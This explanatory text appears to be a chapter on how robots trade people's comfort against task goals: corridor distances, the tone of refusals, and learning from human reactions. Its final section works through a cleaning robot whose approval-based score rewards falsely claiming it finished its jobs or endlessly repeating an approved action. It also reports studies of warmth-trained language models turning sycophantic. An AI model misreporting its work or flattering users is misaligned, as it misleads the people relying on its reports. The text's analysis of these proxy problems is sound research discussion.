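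The researchers recommend treating physical safety as a hard limit, the risk that someone will stop the robot as a second limit, and milder discomfort as a cost to weigh. As an example, they calculated what a robot should do if it had to get within 1.10 metres of a person. With its arms straight out, it had to stop at 1.47 metres, where an estimated 20 per cent of people would already have stopped it. If it then lowered its arms, it could continue to 1.10 metres with an estimated 8 per cent risk of being stopped. They have not tested this on people, and some might find a robot that suddenly moves its arms more alarming than one that keeps them still.

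In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm in a manufacturing task. The arm picked up and placed objects beside a person and moved out of the way when the person's hand came near. Each of the 111 participants, aged 18 to 68, experienced four versions, in which the arm either sped up or slowed down to avoid them and kept either a short or a long distance. They then completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and rated the robot on ten pairs of adjectives, such as aggressive or gentle.

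None of the versions made the work noticeably harder. Distance had no significant effect of its own on any of the adjectives. Slowing down made the robot seem more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and rougher, though many engineers would consider it the courteous choice. The difference in hesitancy was about 0.3 on a four-point scale. With ten scales tested, the weaker results for fragility and roughness could easily be due to chance.

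This is a reason to avoid a formula in which discomfort always rises with speed and falls with distance. But it does not mean that robots should speed up near patients. The adjectives describe the impression the robot made, and a robot can seem strong and confident while frightening someone. A fixed arm beside a workbench is also very different from a machine coming up behind an unsteady person.

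### A worker's mood in the formula

Some designers want the planner to consider people's states of mind as well as their positions. Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, propose a factory robot that estimates how motivated and how aggressive its co-worker is, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The robot can then take on a task, ask the worker to do it, move closer or further away, or "motivate" the worker. It chooses by minimising the expected cost over time, where the cost of each situation is:

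J = k₁ · f₁ + k₂ · f₂.

The first term covers unfinished and unassigned tasks. The second covers distance and is meant to keep the robot further from an aggressive worker. The design has three circles of safety. The smallest encloses the worker's normal movements, the next allows for outstretched arms, and the largest allows for a fall.

The robot cannot observe motivation or aggression, so in the example it guesses them from how fast the worker moves. It assigns an 80 per cent probability to low motivation and low aggression if the worker moves slowly, and 70 per cent to high motivation and high aggression if the worker moves fast. It never assigns more than 5 per cent to the worker being highly motivated and perfectly calm. A worker frozen in fright would look calm and unmotivated, and the robot might respond with encouragement.

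Yusuf and colleagues tested the framework in a simulation, not on people. The simulated robot completed three tasks over 20 time steps, keeping its distance when the work allowed. They set the coefficients inside the two cost terms to 1, describe their values as "selected roughly", and warn against using them in real work without further validation. The simulation shows that a computer can solve the equations, but not that the robot would read a worker's mood correctly or that the worker would want it to do so.

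### The people an average leaves out

Even if a questionnaire measured discomfort perfectly, averaging the answers would hide differences between people. If a route causes 0.1 of discomfort to nine patients and 1.0 to the tenth, the average is 0.19. At a weight of 20, the planner treats that as equivalent to a 3.8-second delay, although the tenth patient may be terrified.

People differ widely in how close they will let a robot come. In Gao's measurements with the robot's arms straight out, people stopped it at an average distance of 98 centimetres, but in more than a third of trials they stopped it before it reached 1.10 metres. A limit had to be 1.47 metres to satisfy people in 80 per cent of trials. Francis and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole distribution, for example as a histogram, because averages hide outliers.

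The people in these experiments may also be calmer than those in a hospital. Gao's participants came mainly from a university community, had an average age of 25, and largely shared an East Asian cultural background. Gao and colleagues warn against using their distances as fixed thresholds for everyone. An old patient who can barely stand might want far more room, and a hospital can't work out how much from Gao's study or Stratton's.

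Besides distance, culture can affect whether people pass on the left or the right, and a robot that follows the wrong custom will keep meeting people head-on. The guidelines also suggest that a robot may need to drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with the same layout.

Someone meeting a robot for the tenth time also reacts differently from someone meeting it for the hundredth. The guidelines cite an earlier experiment in which a robot demonstrated its signals to people in advance, which significantly reduced conflicts when they later passed it in a hallway. A nurse who works beside a robot for months can learn how it behaves, but a patient who stays for three days has much less chance to learn this. A weight on comfort that suits the nurse may therefore be too low for the patient.

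### When the robot always gives way

A robot that gives people's comfort enough weight to keep even the most nervous person comfortable may stop moving, which engineers call the freezing robot problem.

The route example shows how this can happen. At a weight of 20, the discomfort of squeezing past the patient counts as 20 × 0.6 = 12 seconds of delay. Suppose there is no detour and the planner looks only five seconds ahead. Waiting counts as 5 seconds and passing as at least 12, so the robot waits. Five seconds later the comparison is the same, and it waits again. If the planner estimated the whole delay at a minute, the robot would pass at once, but it would then need a limit to stop it from passing dangerously close.

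People do not necessarily make way for a robot that makes way for them. Stratton and colleagues measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid a predicted collision. A positive score meant moving out of the way, and a negative score meant moving towards the collision. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and the people −0.041, so on average the people made collisions slightly more likely.

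Participants in Michigan often ignored the small robot and reached around it for their blocks. It got stuck near the tables, in the way of the person it was meant to avoid, which led to repeated uncomfortable encounters. They reported more discomfort than participants in Toulouse, although their robot weighed a ninth as much. Evidently, a robot that gives way can bother people more than one that continues its task.

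Francis and colleagues compare the problem to four cautious drivers who arrive at a crossroads together and all wait. One of them has to go first or wave another through. A robot can likewise say "on your left" before it passes, or invite the other person to go first. In a hospital corridor, a few words at a reasonable distance may reduce the patient's discomfort more than any change to the weight given to comfort, if the patient can hear them.

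### Who chose the weight

In the studies that used a weighted sum, the researchers chose the weights. Stratton's team, for example, tuned its planner on the robots at both sites. Gao's team used three weights in its planning exercise: 1 for each metre by which the robot missed its goal, 0.05 for each metre it travelled, and 0.25 for changing its posture. A robot that had to get within 1.20 metres of someone lowered its arms and went on. One that had to get within 1.25 metres kept its arms out and stopped 22 centimetres short, because lowering them would have added more to the sum than the missing distance did. This difference comes from the 0.25 weight, which nothing the 41 participants did supports.

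Companies that sell robots presumably set the weight given to people's comfort in much the same way, since a robot needs some weight before it can move. A patient cannot see that weight, so when a robot passes too close, the patient cannot tell whether the weight is too low, the sensor missed a drip stand, or the errand is urgent.

There are good reasons to leave the choice to engineers. They know how quickly the robot can stop and how often its sensors fail, and they can try hundreds of values in simulation and discard the dangerous ones before anyone meets the robot. The numbers also mean little on their own. In Stratton's formula, one weight multiplies a squared distance and another multiplies a measure of intrusion, so asking a patient whether the second should be 2 or 5 would be pointless.

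But engineers are poor judges of how a robot feels to a stranger. Participants at the 2022 symposium reported that people unfamiliar with robots were less forgiving of a robot's errors than robot researchers were, and that researchers were less forgiving than the staff who ran the robots every day. Some described robots that had a good safety record around the development team but then collided with visitors. The team had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way. These are anecdotes, but Francis and colleagues cite studies with similar findings. An engineer who adjusts the weight until the robot feels comfortable to them is therefore likely to stop too early.

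One alternative is to learn the weight from people's choices, so that nobody has to think about units. If someone prefers the detour in the example to the direct route, their weight *w* must be above 20. If they also prefer the direct route to a 40-second route that causes no discomfort, then 20 + 0.6*w* is less than 40, so *w* is below about 33. These two choices narrow the weight to between 20 and about 33.

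Real answers are less consistent. As with Emma's wine orders, a choice may be a mistake or a real preference. If a minority does prefer the direct route, a single learned weight would still send the robot on the detour every time, and the minority's answers would have no effect on the rule.

The learned weight would also depend on whom the engineer asked, since patients would probably choose the detour nearly every time and laboratory staff the direct route. Both groups should at least know how the extra ten seconds would affect the person whose blood the robot is carrying. An engineer could instead let the robot learn from people's reactions as it drives, but a robot that learns to produce good reactions creates other problems.

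A hospital could also make part of the decision itself without learning any weights. It could set one weight for emergency drugs and another for sweets, if it could trust staff to label them honestly. It could ask the engineers for a limit that suits 95 per cent of its own patients instead of 80 per cent of students, and find out how much this would slow deliveries. Most importantly, it could state the limit in metres rather than as a weight such as *w* = 20, which patients and nurses have no way to check. If the rule is that the robot stays at least 1.5 metres from anyone with a drip stand, they can object to it, and they can check with a tape measure whether the robot follows it.

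## Refusing a command: how bluntly a robot should speak

It is harder to check how a robot speaks to people than whether it keeps its distance. Its tone matters especially when it refuses an order. Whether it should obey at all is a separate question, discussed earlier in the example of Emma and her drink. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) also separates when a robot should refuse from how it should phrase the refusal. Once the robot has decided to refuse, the person's feelings affect only the wording.

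### Why a refusal can sting

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson used the word "face" for the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act freely. Face threat is how much a remark damages either one. It depends on how much power the speakers have over each other, how close they are, and how much one is asking of the other.

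A refusal like "I can't reach that shelf" need not reflect badly on anyone. But "That would be wrong" expresses disapproval of what the person wanted, so it threatens their positive face (their desire for approval), and more so if other people are listening.

A robot that refuses a command too harshly may lose people's goodwill and make them less willing to work with it, while too gentle a refusal may suggest that the robot sees little wrong with the request. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams proposed that a refusal's face threat, meaning its threat to the listener's public self-image, should be proportional to the gravity of the request, and tested this in an experiment.

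### A game hint and a wallet

Fifty-eight people in the United States watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaches two students the board game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper answers with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

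Each participant saw all four combinations and rated the robot after each one. On the scales for harshness, politeness and directness, 0 meant not enough, 100 meant too much and 50 was ideal.

The results on harshness fitted the proposal. Participants thought the question was about right for the hint and the rebuke about right for the wallet. They found the rebuke too harsh for the hint and the question too mild for the wallet. Jackson's team reported Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than its rival does. The factor was almost 89,000 for the rebuke being too harsh, but only 2.7 for the question being too mild, which is weak evidence.

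The robot's average likeability fell after each of the four exchanges, but the drop was clear only when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues concluded that designers should err on the side of lower face threat.

The politeness ratings are harder to fit to the proposal. Participants already found Pepper too polite before anyone asked it for anything, rating it about 60 on average. The mild question about the wallet raised this to 67. The rebuke about the hint lowered the rating, bringing it closer to the ideal, even though people found this reply too harsh. Jackson's team thinks the politeness results would have matched the proposal if Pepper had started at the right level. They may be right, but they did not test this. Participants also rated the mild wallet question close to ideal for directness, which does not fit the proposal either.

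Erring towards mildness makes sense if the aim is to keep the robot liked. It would be bad advice if mild refusals made people think the request was acceptable, since people might well like a robot that lets them off. In the experiment, participants judged the wallet request just as wrong after the question as after the rebuke, and thought it equally impermissible for Pepper to obey. So the mild reply did not seem to condone the request, at least to people watching, though the experiment did not measure whether the student would ask again.

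Earlier experiments by Jackson and Williams found that a robot could weaken people's moral judgments just by asking questions about an immoral command. Jackson's team suggests the difference is that neither of Pepper's replies implied it might comply. If someone tells a robot to destroy a notebook, asking which one implies that the robot is willing to destroy one of them. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a method that has the robot say instead that destroying either notebook is forbidden. The danger may therefore come less from a gentle tone than from leaving it unclear whether the robot is refusing.

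The experiment could show that a rebuke suits a request to snoop in a wallet better than it suits a request for a hint. But it used only two requests and two replies, and researchers would need to test several levels of seriousness and bluntness to show that a robot should become steadily blunter as requests become more serious.

### Bob and Alice

Pepper's voice and shape had seemed feminine to the researchers, and they wondered whether this had affected the results. So in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 Americans and a Nao robot. Half of the participants met it as Bob, with a male voice and blue subtitles, and half as Alice, with a female voice and pink subtitles. The harshness results were the same as before, and this time there was strong evidence that the question was too mild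 a response to the wallet command.

How much participants liked the robot depended on its gender, the gender of the person it refused and their own gender. Men tended to like Bob more after a rebuke and Alice less. Women tended to prefer a robot that refused someone of its own apparent gender. Participants also found the robot too polite when it refused a man. These patterns are uncertain because each of the eight gender combinations had only about 15 participants, and many of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

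If the pattern among men is real, a designer who wanted men to like both robots equally would have to make Alice refuse the same request more softly than Bob. This would reinforce a stereotype about how women should speak, so the way of speaking that people rate highest does not always make a good rule.

### Four ways to say no

People have subtler ways of refusing than a mild question or a rebuke. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, tested four of them on 31 people at an engineering university. Each played Riley, who is building a circuit with a colleague, Sam, and a Furhat robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to do four things, which the researchers designed to run from most to least serious: hand over the code Sam needs to collect his pay, take five minutes off their recorded time, agree that Sam is unqualified, and pretend not to recognise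 Sam when he comes back.

The robot's four replies follow politeness strategies that linguists have identified in people:

- Blunt: "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- Chummy: it calls Riley "friend" and asks whether Riley is trying to "get us written up today".
- Formal: it apologises and says it has a duty to remind Riley that "on this team, we don't ask such things".
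- Vague: "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the study online in *We Don’t Ask Such Things* (2025) with 200 people, who watched videos instead of playing Riley and rated each reply from 1 to 7. In the fit column, 4 means the reply was as harsh as the request deserved, and a lower number means it was too polite.

| Reply | Fit | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
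|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.75 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Chummy | 3.39 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Formal | 2.90 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Vague | 3.35 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

The blunt and formal replies did better than the chummy and vague ones on effectiveness and appropriateness. Mott and colleagues therefore argue for "bounded proportionality", in which a robot matches its bluntness to the seriousness of the request but uses only the direct strategies. They recommend the blunt reply for wrongs with material consequences, such as taking someone's pay code, and the formal reply for social wrongs, such as insulting Sam.

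However, the comparison mixes tone with clarity. The vague reply contains no refusal, and one participant asked, "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?" The chummy reply contains no clear refusal either, and it is sarcastic. A friendly reply that included a plain "no" might have done much better. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people did not find the indirect replies less natural.

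The replication also produced mixed evidence on whether bluntness should match gravity. The researchers had predicted that the best-fitting reply would depend on the request, but they found no such interaction and concluded that the data did not support strict matching. However, participants were already comparing the reply with the request when they rated its fit, so matching would not require an interaction. A graver request should lower every reply's score, and a blunter reply should raise the score for every request. This is roughly what happened, so people do seem to have thought that graver requests deserved blunter replies. Adding the two effects gives the blunt reply a fit of about 3.2 for the pay code, which is too polite, and about 4.3 for the prank, which is slightly too harsh.

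Yet they rated the formal reply the most appropriate, as well as the most over-polite. They may believe that Riley deserves harsher words but that a robot should not say them. Mott and colleagues raised this possibility in the first study, noting that people expect to have more social power over a robot than over a person in the same role.

A designer could reasonably go further than the researchers and use the formal reply for everything. It was about as effective as the blunt one and more appropriate, and the replication found no sign that the most effective reply depended on the request. With a single reply, the robot also wouldn't have to judge how serious a request is. Riley might have Sam's permission to collect the code. A robot that called the request "absolutely wrong" would then insult someone who had done nothing wrong.

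### Which reason to give

The gentlest way for a robot to refuse may be to say that it is unable to obey. Emma's robot could say that it cannot open the bottle, which would spare her any criticism. This might be true, but it would suggest that the robot would bring her the drink if it could.

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues tested how people want a robot to refuse a command when it has both a moral and a practical reason to do so. In their videos, someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. Each of the 97 American participants saw three of the nine requests and chose among four refusals after each.

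| Reason the robot gives | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| Moral only | 132 |
| Moral and practical | 126 |
| None | 20 |
| Practical only | 13 |

People wanted the moral reason in 89 per cent of choices, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task made a detectable difference. They disagreed about whether to add the practical reason. Some thought it weakened the moral point, and one wrote that the robot's ability to throw "should not be the decisive factor". Others thought people should know what the robot can do, or hoped it would make whoever gave the order stop insisting.

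The experiment may understate the value of practical information, because Hanson and colleagues had told participants in advance which tasks were difficult for the robot. Someone who does not know this might rely on the robot for something it cannot do. The experiment also tested the moral reason in an easy case, since participants thought even the requests with an empty cup were fairly wrong.

A robot can also offer to do something else. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robot refusals, includes a supervisor who orders a robot to lift an overloaded crate. In one reply the robot says it is worried about safety, and in another it says it cannot lift the crate safely but offers to bring a dolly. Pepper could have offered to explain the rules again to both students. Such an offer lets the person continue without dwelling on the mistake, but a robot can't always make one. A robot told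 to look through someone's wallet, for example, has no acceptable version of the task to offer.

### Tact as a formula

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, tried to put the balance into a weighted sum. In simplified notation, a reply's score is the following, added up over everyone who hears it, including the person who made the request:

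|S − B| − |S − C| − β · |S − C| − I · F.

S is how wrong the request is, B is how wrong the listener thought it was, and C is how wrong the reply makes it sound. The weight β is an extra penalty for misstating how wrong the request is. F is the reply's face threat, and I is how much the requester cares about looking good to that listener.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one person hears the reply, S is 8, B is 2 and β is 1. Suppose also that the face threat equals the gravity the reply conveys, so F = C.

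| Gravity the reply conveys | Score if I = 1 | Score if I = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (accurate) | −2 | −18 |
| 4 | −6 | −14 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 |

The best reply is accurate when I is 1, but makes the request sound perfectly acceptable when I is 3. Each point of understatement reduces accuracy by 2 points and embarrassment by I points, so with these assumptions the robot switches from full honesty to none as soon as I passes 2. It would mislead the people who care most about their image, such as a manager giving an improper order in front of staff. A hard limit would prevent this by requiring every refusal to make clear that the robot is refusing and why.

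Wen and Williams call their model naive and list several things it leaves out. A victim may not want a robot to speak up for them, because this can make them look unable to defend themselves. Some embarrassment may also be useful, and Confucian ethics values a sense of shame as part of moral growth. But a robot that counted embarrassment as a benefit might look for chances to shame people in public.

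### From videos to a patient's home

Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines is an author of every study on tone and reasons described here, so the findings still need independent confirmation. Most participants were Americans watching someone else be refused. The 31 people who played Riley heard the refusals themselves, but they were reading from a script and had nothing at stake. No study followed people over weeks of working with a refusing robot, so the idea that harshness damages cooperation rests on likeability ratings, not on how people later behaved.

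The results may not apply to other cultures either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a high score on a Western measure of politeness does not show that a system behaves appropriately everywhere.

Emma's case also differs because all the requests in these experiments were unfair or unkind to someone else, whereas her drink mainly affects her. Telling her "It's wrong!" would treat a personal choice, or an illness, as an offence. Participants in the Pepper experiment also saw the student and the robot as near equals, but Emma depends on her robot for meals. She might find even a formal refusal humiliating, and she cannot easily walk away.

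### Is tact a kind of manipulation?

A robot that chooses its words so that people keep liking it is influencing them. Its maker benefits if people like it, and they may not realise that someone designed the wording for this purpose. The risk grows if the robot learns its wording from people's reactions, since it may learn to flatter them.

The usual reply to the charge that gentle refusals manipulate people is that every refusal influences them, even a blunt or silent one. People also soften their own refusals, and few would call a nurse manipulative for saying no kindly.

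This is a good argument for a kind tone, but it does not justify hiding the refusal or the reason for it. If the robot said it was unable to obey when its real objection was moral, it would mislead Emma, however considerate it sounded. Even the formal reply has a small problem, because it begins with "I am sorry" and a robot presumably feels no regret. Nobody has tested whether people would like the reply as much without those words.

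Many participants in the replication cared less about the robot's wording than about what else it might do. About 20 were concerned about the data it collected, including whether it would report Riley to a supervisor. Another 17 worried about its power to enforce its designers' norms, and about 15 asked about its creators' values and biases. Mott and colleagues concluded that such concerns should come before finding the best phrase, and that sometimes a robot should not rebuke people at all.

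The formal reply does not answer these questions. It says that "we" don't ask such things, although Riley is on the team and has just asked. If Emma's doctor has told a care robot not to bring her alcohol, the robot could tell her that instead. She might still be angry, but she would know to take it up with her doctor.

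## Training on people's reactions: when pleasing becomes the goal

In the experiments on refusals, researchers wrote the robot's replies and asked people to rate them. A robot could instead try out replies and keep the ones people react well to. It could learn in the same way how fast to drive past a patient or when to interrupt a nurse. Nobody would have to write a rule, but the robot would learn to do whatever gets a good reaction, which is not always what it should do.

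### Learning from a button

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an early method called TAMER. A person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program estimates how much approval each action will get and takes the action with the highest estimate. In TAMER's simplest form, the program corrects its estimates step by step, like the learning program for the mail robot at the lift. But it learns from one person's key presses during the task instead of an earlier survey. If the person presses nothing, the program doesn't change its estimates, because the person may have stopped watching.

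People also take time to react. In one test, a simulated car chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so the program spread the credit for each key press over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained the program to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines on average. Programs that searched for a good strategy on their own cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, and they learned nothing in the first hundred games. At least a quarter of the human trainers did not know how to program.

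Because the program is designed only to gain approval, a trainer can teach it almost any behaviour, such as arranging cushions the way an owner likes. But the trainer has to be able to judge what the program has just done. Knox and Stone did not resolve how to handle tasks where the trainer sometimes can't see the behaviour or its results come later, as with much housework.

### From buttons to faces

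A patient may wince or smile at a robot passing in a corridor, but won't press buttons to rate it. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to make a program learn from reactions like these. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid participants in proportion to the taxi's points so that they would care how it did. Participants were told that their reactions were being recorded, but not that a program would learn from them.

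Before training a program, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the recorded faces alongside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three objects from best to worst. On average they put about 60 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Only one of the six was clearly better than chance.

A neural network trained on the participants' facial and head movements also beat guessing. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi adjusted its driving to their faces and scored better than random driving with nine of them. The team then used the network on recordings of a robot arm sorting rubbish. The ranking it produced from the pooled reactions had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking, where 1 would be perfect and guessing would average 0.

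These conditions were favourable because the participants sat in an isolated room, watched one machine and had money at stake in what it did. A hospital patient may wince because of a stitch or frown at a phone call, so a robot there would first have to work out whether the reaction had anything to do with the robot.

Later work has tried other signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used people's brain signals to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm did much better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with a detailed reward that engineers had written. But the method requires people to wear sensors, which few bystanders would agree to do.

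### What a face can tell a robot

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the main review of the evidence, challenges the common assumption that one can readily infer a person's emotion from their face. *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary by the review's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, describes a widespread belief that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a unique and reliable expression. Barrett and her co-authors say that software might detect facial movements but not their psychological meaning, according to Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science*.

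A later study looked at actors, who are experts at making emotions recognisable. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* reports that the actors made different faces for the same emotion, and that similar faces did not reliably express the same emotion. Some psychologists think faces carry more information than this suggests, especially together with the voice and body, if researchers look for dozens of emotions instead of six. Even so, a robot would need information about the situation as well as the face.

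An invented example shows how much the situation matters. Suppose patients smile at a robot on 50 per cent of the occasions when it pleases them and 20 per cent of those when it makes them nervous. On a ward where it pleases half the patients, the share of smiles that come from pleased patients is:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 71 per cent.

On a ward where it pleases only one patient in five, the share is:

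(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 38 per cent.

A robot that learned on the first ward to interpret smiles as approval would misread most smiles on the second.

Cui's network avoids part of the problem because it learns which facial movements tend to follow good and bad events, without labelling any emotion. But it does not take the situation into account either, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

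A more careful approach is to treat a reaction as a reason to ask whether something is wrong. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that helps someone assemble a bench or pack boxes. The arm pauses if, while it is moving or within three seconds afterwards, the person's face or speech suggests that something has gone wrong. It then asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"

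Fourteen people worked with this robot, which watched for their reactions, and another 14 with a version that waited for them to report errors. On the bench, both versions caught every error, but the first took 9.0 seconds on average and the second 11.2. People were also more satisfied with how the first handled errors.

One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. When someone answers that all is well, the robot temporarily requires stronger evidence from their face that something is wrong. A person who is too polite to complain therefore makes the robot less likely to respond to their frowns.

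Researchers have started to compare such systems in contests. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) describes the first, held in 2024, which used 89 sessions between 23 people and a robot well-being coach. Entrants had to detect the robot's mistakes, the user's awkwardness and breakdowns in the interaction. Separating these makes sense because a robot can do its job correctly and still embarrass someone. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) covered failures in conversation. But *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of people's reactions to failures by a medical robot, notes that conversations about trip planning differ substantially from fetching medical items under time pressure.

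### Seven jobs out of ten

Even if a robot could read approval perfectly, approval would only be a proxy, something measurable that engineers use in place of what matters. Suppose a cleaning robot has done seven of its ten jobs when its owner comes home. If it reports this honestly, the owner's approval is 0.6. If it claims to have finished, approval is 0.9. The robot's score is a weighted sum of task performance, T, and approval, A:

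U = w_T · T + w_A · A.

| Report | Task performance | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I did seven of the ten jobs" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 · w_T + 0.6 · w_A |
| "I have finished" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 · w_T + 0.9 · w_A |

The lie scores higher by 0.3 · w_A, so any positive weight on approval favours it. Making the task ten times as important doesn't help, because that raises both scores equally. In the corridor, an engineer can look for a reasonable balance between discomfort and time, but this case has no such balance to find. Even with a weight of zero on approval, the two reports only tie.

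If task performance is also measured by the owner's report, the incentive to lie is even stronger. An owner who believes the lie will record ten jobs as done, which raises both parts of the score.

A robot can learn to make false reports without intending to deceive. It might mistakenly report that it has finished, because a sensor missed three of the jobs, and get a warmer reaction than usual. A method like TAMER would then raise its estimate of how well people react to that report, and the robot would make it more often.

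There is some evidence that people approve of poor work. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. The arm failed in half the recordings each person saw, yet participants averaged 1.7 positive reactions for every negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute face with large eyes. They could react several times during a recording, so even a fair judge might not have given equal numbers of each. The difference between the faces could also be due to chance (p = 0.061). Eggers and colleagues cite an earlier Tetris experiment in which 17 per cent of trainers kept approving of a program that played terribly.

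Too much approval can also keep a robot from finishing its task if it adds up the approval it expects in future. Suppose the owner gives it 1 point each time it wipes the table, and it values each later point 10 per cent less than the one before. Wiping the table forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, so if finishing the room earns 5 points once, the robot keeps wiping. TAMER avoids this problem by considering only the next reaction, but that also leaves out the owner's annoyance on finding the bathroom dirty an hour later.

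Eggers and colleagues tried to fix this by having the program randomly turn some of a user's approval into disapproval if that user often approves of bad actions. This improved learning in a small simulation. But the program needs a separate score to identify bad actions, and a robot with a reliable score like that would need people's approval much less.

### Training models to sound warm

A maker may also want a robot to sound kind, and the most detailed evidence on the effects of this comes from chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer answers and checked whether they made more mistakes. Their paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, appeared in Nature in April 2026, after a July 2025 preprint with a blunter title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

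The team asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations, adding empathy, reassurance and a friendly tone while leaving the facts unchanged. They then trained GPT-4o, two Llama models, a Mistral model and a Qwen model on the rewritten responses. These were text models from 2024, and the experiment involved no robots.

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. The gap between the warm models and the originals also depended on what else the user wrote:

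| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models therefore did worst with people who were both upset and mistaken, and these people may need a correct answer most. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

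Standard tests would have missed much of this. All the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, which did about as well as the originals or better. This suggests that warmth caused the errors, although the warm and cold responses may have differed in other ways.

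A newer study, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), disputes part of the explanation. It also trained models on conversations from this source, with controls that used the same data. It attributes much of the damage to the conversations, which differed from the models' earlier training data, and less to the warm rewriting. This is hard to reconcile with the cold models' results, unless a direct and concise style made up for the damage. But the study does not rule out warmth as a partial cause. When the researchers rewarded models for empathy, the models became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about false beliefs.

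Ibrahim's models learned from rewritten text rather than from people's approval, so the experiment does not show what happens when a robot learns from reactions. It does suggest that a maker who asks only for a kinder tone may also change what the robot says. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work closer to the cleaning robot's problem, in which training on people's preferences made models seem more helpful while reducing their accuracy.

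Some of these findings should apply to robots that speak through language models, as those in the ERR@HRI 2.0 contest did. If a maker had trained the model to be warm, the robot might agree with a sad patient who wrongly believes she can stop taking her heart tablets. But these experiments did not test how a robot would move, and they do not show that it would misreport its own work, which it could check against a log.

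### What reactions can add

Despite these problems, a robot can learn things from people's reactions that no rule-writer knows. In the experiment with the approaching humanoid, people differed widely in how close they let it come. A fixed distance that suits the most nervous patient makes the robot slow for everyone else, whereas a robot that backs off when a patient stiffens could suit them all. Reacting also takes no extra effort, and the robot can learn from bystanders who cannot speak its language or whom nobody thought to survey.

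When a robot learns from people's reactions, an engineer still decides which reactions count as good and what the robot may change in response. A patient whose wince slows the robot has influenced the rule but may not know it, and can hardly object to a rule nobody has written down. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions without their consent and use them to make advertisements or political messages more persuasive.

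People who know how the robot learns can take advantage of it. Cui and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot trying to get through busy walkways without disruption. A visitor who scowls at it on purpose could teach it to keep out of everyone's way, and the laboratory would wait longer for its samples.

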